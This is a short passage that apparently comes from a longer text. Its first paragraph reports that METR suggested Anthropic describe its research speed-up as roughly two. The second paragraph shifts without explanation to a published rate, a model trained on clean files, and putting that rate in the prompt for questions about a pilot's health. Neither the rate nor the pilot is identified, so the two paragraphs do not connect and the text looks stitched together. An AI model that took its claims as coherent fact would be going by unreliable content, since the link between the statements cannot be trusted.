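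Brinsa reports that METR suggested it would have been more informative to describe Anthropic's research speed-up as roughly two rather than less than two. That wording would not have revealed any more of the company's confidential data.

A published rate may still have little effect on a model that was also trained on thousands of clean files. A developer who knows the rate can put it in the prompt whenever someone asks about a pilot's health, rather than rely on training.
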